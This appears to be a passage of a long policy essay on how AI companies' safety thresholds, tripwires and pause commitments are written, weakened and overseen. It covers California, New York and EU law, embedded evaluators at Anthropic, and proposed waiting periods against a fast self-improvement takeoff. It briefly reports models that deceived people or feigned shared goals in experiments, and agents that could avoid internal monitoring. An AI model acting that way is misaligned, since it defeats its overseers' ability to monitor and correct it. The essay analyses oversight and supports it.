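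These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The wording still matters for a tripwire, because a company can keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedged their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

Two companies revised their frameworks while the team was scoring them. One of them, xAI, committed in February 2025 to having outside experts test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies to "may notify".

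In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled pace from its threshold for AI research, which then referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", with no figure. So when the company reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup, readers had no published number to compare with that finding. In the same revision, the company replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell who would decide.

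Google has also published safety information late. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

### Standards that depend on rivals

Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have rules that take their rivals' behavior into account. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that adopting its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's threshold, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it would not apply if another company's model already made the same attack possible.

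Google DeepMind has since removed its general condition, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains more specific ones. When deciding whether to release a model that someone could misuse, the company may consider that similar models are already available with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. It can also accept a model's security if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If every company used that test, any level of security would pass as long as they all had the same level.

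The security test also covers Google DeepMind's two thresholds for AI research. A model that reaches one of them must have adequate security, but further development does not have to wait for other safeguards. The company requires those only before it releases the model or puts it to a high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. That internal use matters most in a takeoff, and the decision belongs to a governance body the company does not name.

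Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own. If a dangerous model is already on sale, a second company may prevent very little harm by holding back its own. The problem comes when many companies reason this way. For example, three companies might have safeguards that stop 95, 90 and 80 percent of attempts at misuse. The first two have a rule that they must do no worse than their least careful rival, and the third has no rule. If the third company releases a model that stops only 60 percent, the other two may drop to 60 as well without breaking their rule.

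These companies are in effect promising to pause if their rivals do, with no way to check whether they have. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard for a company to know how careful its competitors are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. Each company that wants to continue can then assume the worst about the others.

### Is a weaker rule a better-informed one?

The best defense of all this revision is that nobody knew how to write these rules at the start. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that AI companies should treat safety policies the way technology companies treat products, by releasing a rough version, finding out what is wrong with it and improving it. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, and he thought the realistic alternative to rough commitments was years without any. He wanted critics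 to ask how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the questions they had left open.

Companies did label their early policies as drafts. OpenAI put "Beta" in the title of its first framework, and Google DeepMind called its own exploratory. But revising a promise is different from updating an app. Users lose little from a bug that an update fixes, whereas someone who took a job or held back a bill because a company promised to pause cannot go back and choose differently when the company releases a revised policy without that promise.

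Karnofsky now thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometer race, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. That sounds right for getting security work done, but it is less useful for a tripwire. A company that promises only what it expects to achieve will never have to stop because of its promises, and a tripwire has to cover the case where the company *cannot* build the safeguards in time.

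Kydland and Prescott's theory helps to separate learning from weakening. The government on the flood plain learns nothing between announcing its policy and abandoning it. A company that is really learning should be able to point to something it could not have known when it made the promise. Four further questions can be answered from public documents:

- Did the change come as a model neared the threshold?
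- Did it reduce what the company must do?
- Did the company add something of equal strength, meaning something that could stop it in the same circumstances?
- Who approved the change, and did they stand to gain from it?

| Change | Was the threshold near? | Did duties shrink? | Equal substitute? | Who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | Partly; the upper threshold also became easier to reach | Partly | The company itself |
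| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes, by eight days | Yes | No | Its board |
| xAI, August 2025 | Unknown | Yes | None apparent | The company itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Apparently not, for AI research | Yes | Not for the missing figure | Unnamed internal bodies |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, for AI research | Yes | More disclosure, but no equal duty to stop | Its board |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Unknown | No, security rose | Not needed | Unnamed internal bodies |
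| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Mixed | Not needed | Its board |

Anthropic's May 2025 change does worst on these tests. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision is the clearest case of a company tightening its rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, welcomed the stronger protection against insiders and the new, earlier warning levels, but found the governance section thin.

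Judging a change to a safety standard by its timing alone can mislead. People learn most about a standard when they try to meet it, so honest corrections will often come late. Anthropic rewrote its AI research threshold in July 2026, when its pace of progress was already close to the limit, and declared four months later that it had crossed the new one. Google DeepMind dropped its figure when no crossing seemed close. The timing makes that change look innocent, but it may do more than Anthropic's rewrite to prevent a clear result later.

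The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it a year earlier, and that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

Part of that explanation is new, because Anthropic had learned how long it can remain unclear how dangerous a model is. This is a good reason to redraw thresholds. But METR had already written about the worry over careless rivals in 2023, and Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Those parts of the case look more like time inconsistency, because the drawbacks of pausing had been foreseeable all along and were now closer.

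In every row of the table, the company bound by the rule had the final say on changing it. Even without an outside custodian, it would help if a company could tighten its rules at once but had to wait before loosening them, as Larkfield does with its ninety days' notice. Ninety days is almost all of a three-month takeoff, so the company would have to go through it under the rules it started with. That would be a serious drawback if the rules were bad, which gives companies a reason to fix them beforehand.

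### Lines from 2020

Some critics think that companies' written policies already concede too much. They propose a retroactive if-then commitment, which means imagining what a careful person would have written in 2020, before anyone had got used to the technology, and treating companies as though they had signed it. Such a person might have written that developers should pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done both in experiments, and the industry did not stop. The critics add that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has clearly crossed a line.

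One reply is that these would have been bad lines. Deception first appeared in models too weak to do much damage with it, often in tests that researchers had built to provoke it. Researchers learned a great deal from studying those models, and an industry-wide pause then might have delayed that work. Hindsight also makes it too easy to pick something models have already done and say that a careful person would have drawn the line there, while forgetting other lines from 2020 that no model has crossed.

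But companies can say that a line was badly chosen after a model crosses any line, including one they drew themselves. The point about weak models is also much less convincing now. If someone had asked in 2020 what a developer should do after an AI broke into another company's computers during testing, probably few people would have suggested pausing one kind of training for two weeks.

Thresholds that companies have published are a fairer test than imaginary ones. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job with a higher one, two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the old one. It had promised that if a model crossed the threshold, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that it no longer promises to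 write one. Anthropic may have been right that the old threshold was too low, and its sabotage report meant that little was lost immediately. But outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether Anthropic changed the threshold because it was set wrong or because it had become inconvenient.

A company could make this easier by publishing, with each threshold, the harm it is supposed to prevent and the evidence that would show the threshold to be wrong. For the entry-level researcher threshold, that evidence might be a year in which such models did a large share of the research without speeding it up or escaping anyone's control. When a model reached the threshold, people could check for that evidence and keep the threshold if it didn't exist. Someone outside the company would have to check, because its managers would be weighing the evidence just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

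## Can law and outside inspectors hold companies to their rules?

California and the European Union now regulate the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. All three let companies choose their own thresholds, and none forbids them to raise a threshold just before a model reaches it. Outside inspectors have worked inside Anthropic since autumn 2026 and can see unpublished evidence, but have no power to stop anything.

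### California, New York and Europe

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies when models reach them. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards, and the law doesn't require it to halt at any threshold.

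But the company must also comply with the framework it wrote. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than criticism. It now risks a civil penalty, and another if it makes a materially misleading statement about whether it complied.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can easily break a promise to halt within a day but can hardly break one to "consider" pausing. There is no evidence that any company has weakened its framework for this reason, but a lawyer reviewing a draft would probably suggest the vaguer wording.

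A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The company does not have to get approval or notify anyone before making the change.

Suppose Larkfield had no outside panel and no rule about notice. On 1 May it raises its threshold from twenty completed projects to thirty, and on 3 May its model completes twenty-three. If Larkfield publishes the change by 31 May, it has probably broken no law, and the model has had four weeks to work on its successor. The state's Attorney General could argue that Larkfield had to follow the rules on its website until it posted new ones. SB 53 doesn't settle this, but the 30 days it allows for publishing a change suggest that the change can take effect before the public sees it.

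In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It published the new policy and its reasons the same day, which is all the law requires for a material modification.

SB 53 does not require a company to adopt a good rule for amending its framework, but a company can bind itself more tightly by adopting one, because the duty to comply would cover that rule too. If the framework requires ninety days' notice before the company loosens a threshold, for example, skipping the notice would be a violation.

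New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and no company could have rewritten that limit. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and made the rest of the act similar to California's law, including the 30-day deadline for companies to publish changes to their rules. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within its financial regulator.

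The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. They promise to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and to continue developing or selling a model only if they find its risks acceptable. When they change a framework, they must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

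A signatory could still move a tier just before its model reached it, but a regulator would see the new text within about a week and could object. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each commitment in light of its aim. If a company moved a tier only to avoid the consequences of reaching it, the AI Office could treat the change as a breach, even if the company had filed every document on time.

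The European system is less open to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports on new models with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the thresholds | The company | The company | The company, with the AI Office reviewing its choice |
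| Notice of a change | Public, within 30 days | Public, within 30 days | To the AI Office, within five business days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered, with confidential summaries | Much as in California | Doubtful if the company never plans to release the model |
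| May a company raise a threshold just before reaching it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the regulator may reject its reasons |

If Larkfield had revenue of $20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty would equal about 26 minutes of revenue and Europe's about eleven days. In a takeoff, the gain from continuing could be many times larger than either penalty. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. That would hurt a company that depends on customers more than it would hurt one that uses its best model only for research. SB 53 lets California's Attorney General sue for a penalty but does not provide for an order to stop.

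### What the laws miss inside a company

SB 53 covers internal use, unlike most earlier rules. A company's framework must address the dangers of its internal models, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those dangers every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A three-month takeoff could start and finish between two summaries.

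The summaries might also omit the risk of a fast takeoff. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make or release weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Tripling the pace of AI research is not in itself any of these things, so a company could leave AI research out of its thresholds and still comply.

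The law might not apply to the model. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover only "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Anthropic voluntarily applies its policy to these models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, but the Legislature would have to pass a new law to change it.

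The EU AI Act has a different gap, because its duties for general-purpose models depend on a company placing a model on the European market. The Act's code of practice also covers the development of models that a company intends to sell there, but a company that keeps a model inside its San Francisco laboratory can argue that the Act doesn't apply.

### What Washington can do

Federal law does not require safety frameworks. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

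In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) described the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In October, a Lawfare analysis called this a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The government controls the criteria, so a company can't make late amendments to them. But companies can't prepare for criteria they have never seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them equally. Because the order is about releases, a company in a takeoff could also cooperate fully while still using its best model internally for research.

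Dario Amodei's June proposal to Congress would have let the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his November proposal an early outline. It covers more than model releases. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. The proposal would also let the government block risky training and impose a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

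Existing laws give officials no power over training, and the effect of such a power would depend on what happens while officials are still deciding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal proposal that would require the government's AI testing center, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the company could go ahead. The institute concluded that such a requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up. A takeoff would make this worse, because models would arrive faster than a government can hire. OpenAI's internal rule for security alerts has a better default, because the activity is supposed to stop unless someone can show within the time limit that the alert is false.

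### Is it regulatory capture?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most.

The suspicion is reasonable. An audit that takes fifty people is a small expense for Anthropic but might ruin a new competitor. A company that is ahead may also like rules that make it hard for others to overtake it. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for stronger public control and nearly the opposite of Sacks's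 complaint.

Amodei (2026) acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The details of his proposals count against the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. A power to block training would also apply first to whichever company was training the strongest model, which by Karpf's account is Anthropic.

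A bill can change a great deal in Congress, so it makes more sense to judge the final text than Amodei's motives. A law captured by the industry would probably impose the same paperwork on small developers as on large ones, override stricter state laws, and leave testing to firms that depend on the companies they test. SB 53 avoids the first problem by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

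### A tripwire in a statute

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits.

The list of traits would make the ban a tripwire, because Congress would name the warning signs in advance and any system that showed them would be illegal, whatever its developer had written in a framework. The traits would also leave a safety margin, as Larkfield does by setting its threshold at twenty of forty projects.

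Only Congress could change the list, so no company could rewrite this threshold as its model approached it. But Congress would be slow to correct a mistake. A November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. If that is right, the list would give no warning of a takeoff, because models had met the condition before anyone voted on it. The bill would then ban much of the present industry.

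Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority for the next Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Democrats will control both houses from January. The bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Its drafters would also have to specify how much human involvement makes self-improvement legal. At some companies, AI already writes most of the code while people choose the projects. Forbidding that arrangement would put those companies in violation at once, but if the law allowed it, a company might keep one person approving every step and claim to comply.

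### Custodians inside the companies

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is unusually powerful for an internal custodian, because its trustees can choose a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic says that in April 2026 they also gained the right to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers it selects. Anthropic must brief them regularly.

The trustees can therefore learn a lot, and they could eventually replace the people in charge. But none of these powers lets them halt a training run, and the board only has to consult them before changing the safety policy. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

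OpenAI's safety committee has a more direct power. It can halt a model's release, as the company's memorandum with California confirms, and it could do so within a day. But in a takeoff, the company's research would continue at full speed even if the committee blocked every release. Both bodies also rely largely on the companies to tell them what is happening.

### Inspectors with desks at Anthropic

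In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The evaluators' job includes checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examining its training processes as well as finished models. They can therefore look at internal models, which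 rules about releases don't cover.

METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to Сизов (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

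These terms are better than those for METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which METR said let Anthropic redact any non-public information. But if the narrower categories had applied to that study, Anthropic might still have been able to remove most of the evidence it redacted. Evidence of a software-only takeoff would largely concern training methods and how the company uses its computing power, and Anthropic lists both among the things it cannot share publicly.

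Even so, METR could publish its conclusion that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Officials who trust METR could act on that conclusion, but they would have no way to check it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR, however, works at Anthropic by invitation, and the announced terms give it no power to stop training or a release.

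In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No," arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

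Such strict rules would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because the field is small and its members know one another. Anthropic's standard is looser and mainly excludes evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. An evaluator who can lose access has a reason to soften criticism, even if the company never makes a threat. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

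Inspectors need a standard to apply as well as legal authority. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing comparable exists for the danger of losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine its developers, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an outsider to prove false. Cotra is cautioning against overrating the kind of work her own employer, METR, does, though the essay gives her personal views.

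Even basic comparisons between models are difficult. A weaker model working as an agent can outperform a stronger one if the software around it is better, according to Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss what the company can do with it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

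The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential material, and safety researchers can break them. But whatever OpenAI intended, other employees may conclude that it is safest to tell evaluators less. Information was still reaching outsiders, though. In three weeks of testing with deep access, two outside researchers found several ways OpenAI's agents could have avoided the company's internal monitoring, and METR published them on 22 October.

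SB 53 would do little to help an employee in this position. It protects staff responsible for addressing the risk of serious safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or that the company has violated the act. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, a court can quickly order it to stop, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This protection is strong, but the list of people employees may tell does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The California Legislature could add approved evaluators to the list with a single sentence.

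### Who could act within weeks?

Suppose Larkfield, again without its panel, raises its threshold on a Monday. On Tuesday its model exceeds the old threshold, and the company starts using it to develop the next model. The table shows who would find out and what they could do about it.

| Who | When they would probably know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's safety staff | The same day | Warn state or federal officials, with legal protection if the danger is serious enough |
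| Embedded evaluators | Within days, if staff talk to them | Publish their findings after redactions |
| A committee like OpenAI's | When managers report it | Block a release, but not the research |
| The EU's AI Office | Within about a week, if Larkfield has signed the code and the model falls under it | Question the change, then investigate and perhaps fine the company or restrict sales |
| California's Attorney General | Up to 30 days after the change | Sue for up to $1 million per violation, if there was one |
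| The Commerce Department | When somebody tells it | Restrict access within hours, under disputed authority |

The state laws mostly punish companies after the fact, and Larkfield may not have done anything they punish. Europe's regulator would find out sooner, but a contested investigation could outlast a short takeoff. The evaluators would know early enough to matter, but they could only publish their findings. The Commerce Department acted within hours in June, but it was responding to a tip about a released model, and its order did not stop Anthropic's research.

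So the people most likely to see a takeoff in time cannot stop it, and the officials who might be able to would have to hear about it from someone else. Amodei's plan includes both evaluators and a government power to block training. It would work much faster if evaluators sent their warnings straight to the official who held that power, and if training paused until the official decided.

A company could set up part of this now, without Congress. It could write into its framework that training halts when its embedded evaluators declare a threshold crossed, and that any change to this rule takes ninety days. If the framework covered the model, SB 53 would require the company to keep both promises. The maximum penalty would still be $1 million per violation, but the evaluators would witness the violation and be free to publish what they saw.

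## Would waiting periods and shared limits work better than a pledge to stop?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a rule that would slow a takeoff even if nobody noticed that it had begun. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

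Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Anthropic has for years used AI to write code for filtering training data, which he considers unremarkable, but he thinks it would be dangerous for a company to let models build their successors without human involvement. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the two. A waiting period can draw that line without sorting research tasks into safe and dangerous ones, because it restricts only when a company may start using its newest model.

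Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

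### How a waiting period differs from a tripwire

A waiting period is also a fixed response to a fixed condition, but the condition is an ordinary event, the completion of a stronger model. The rule doesn't require anyone to establish that research has sped up or that AI is the cause, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. Someone still has to decide whether a new model is a significant advance, but that is easier to judge, and a wrong answer means the company waits once unnecessarily.

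Unlike a promise to pause at a distant threshold, a waiting period also constrains the company from the first model onward, so the company and outside observers learn within months whether it can tolerate the rule. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland welcomed Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown.

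### What the wait could gain

Suppose it takes *g* days to build each generation of models with the help of the one before. If research stops for a waiting period of *w* days between generations, each cycle becomes (*g* + *w*) ÷ *g* times as long.

| Time to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12 percent longer) | 180 days (50 percent longer) | 210 days (75 percent longer) |
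| 30 days | 44 days (47 percent longer) | 90 days (3 times as long) | 120 days (4 times as long) |
| 14 days | 28 days (twice as long) | 74 days (5.3 times as long) | 104 days (7.4 times as long) |

A fixed waiting period is a mild restriction when models take months to build but a severe one when they take weeks. Fixed intervals between tests or reports become too loose as development speeds up, because models can change more between checks.

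A fixed wait also stops the generation time from shrinking toward zero, which Toby Ord identified as the condition for growth to go vertical. Suppose the first generation takes 120 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into 240 days. A 14-day wait after each generation would limit the first year to eight, and a 90-day wait would limit it to two.

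Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the 14-day wait would do little. He supposed that Anthropic would build six more generations before it could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during the waits, which would total 84 days. He thought even this was generous, since six generations might be far too many. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop.

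Still, 84 days would nearly double the length of a three-month takeoff. Unlike a tripwire, which speeds up the decision, a waiting period adds time to respond. In the earlier example, a tripwire took eleven weeks to work, leaving two weeks to spare in a thirteen-week takeoff. An 84-day wait would add twelve weeks, leaving fourteen to spare. A new law, which took 48 weeks, would still come too late. Six waits of 90 days would add 77 weeks, enough to pass the law with 42 weeks to spare.

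These figures are upper limits, because the company could continue its research with its previous model during the wait. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. In a 90-day wait, the company does 180 days' worth of unaided research instead of 270. Once it can use the new model, it needs 30 days to make up the difference, so the wait delays it by 30 days rather than 90. If the new model were ten times as fast as the old one, the delay would be 81 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine it.

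Lifland therefore forecasts shorter delays than simple multiplication suggests. He assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in an AI model, however small. In his group's forecasting model, this delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

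Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent that time on alignment. Lifland estimates that the waiting period he proposed would provide less than six months. An agency could lengthen the wait, but it would then have to judge how much danger there was, and the companies would dispute its judgment.

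The wait also gives evaluators time to work. METR's eleven-week study would just fit into 90 days, but not 60. Fourteen days is enough for a prepared team to run existing tests, but probably too short to investigate a surprising result.

### What the rule leaves open

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Five updates that each speed up research by 10 percent together produce a 61 percent speedup, but each might be too small to count as a significant advance. A law could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that went through a wait, instead of with the previous update.

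It is also unclear when the waiting period would start. Companies keep improving a model after its main training, and an unfinished version may already be better at research than any earlier model. If the wait begins only when training is complete, a company could use the unfinished version before then. If every later improvement restarts the wait, the company might never be allowed to use the model.

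Anthropic's rule restricts research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, so work on safety can continue. This is sensible because the wait would achieve less if researchers could not use the best model to find its own flaws. But safety and capabilities research overlap. A tool that shows why a model fails at a task can help someone make the model safer or more capable. A more efficient way to run safety tests may also make every other experiment more efficient.

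During the wait, staff could also prepare experiments for the new model and start them on the first permitted day. Häggström calls the result a technological overhang, meaning progress that builds up during a delay and then comes quickly once it ends. Embedded evaluators could check that nobody used the model early, but they could hardly stop people from planning.

A company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. If it is three months ahead and research stops during each wait, a 90-day wait uses up its lead after one model, while 14-day waits use it up after six or seven. This probably explains much of the difference between the wait Amodei recommended for everyone and the one he adopted. Häggström objects that Amodei will not impose the longer wait on Anthropic without assurances that OpenAI and others will do the same.

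### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced other delays in the same essay. Some reports treated them together as a pause, but they stopped different things.

| Step | What Anthropic held back | What could continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed pre-training | The start of the main training run for its next generation, from November to January | Other research and development | January at the earliest; later if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security |
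| Paused general releases | New frontier models for the general public | Sales of existing models | When its classifiers against misuse improve |
| Delayed internal use | Full deployment of one frontier model inside the company | More limited internal use | No public date |
| Waiting period | Each new frontier model's use in capabilities research | The same research with earlier models | 14 days after training |

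The delay of at least six weeks applies to the start of a training run, not the release of a finished model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, besides waiting, the company had in recent months moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total is hard to interpret unless we know how serious the issues were, but few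 companies would move senior researchers off capabilities work for show.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, postponing the run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right. A company that launches its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, but its researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, so the run that begins in January should produce a better model than the one planned for November.

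No published tripwire required the delay. Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but its policy requires a delay only if its rivals are clearly behind or demonstrably safe. Amodei and his colleagues decided to wait anyway. Their decision counts against the claim that action requires rules made in advance, as does the Commerce Department's order in June, which officials issued without a threshold.

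The narrower claim, that only earlier decisions can bind a company during a takeoff, still holds. Anthropic controlled the length of its delay, and chose to delay when training a new generation of models still took months. It has published no test that its security must pass before training begins, so outsiders cannot tell in January whether it was satisfied with its security or just impatient. The people who chose the delay can also end it, and they would be under far more pressure to do so in a takeoff with a rival two weeks behind.

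Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month, and they were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day the delay was announced. One morning's price can reflect many things, but there was no sign that investors would immediately punish a company for being careful.

### Limits that every company shares

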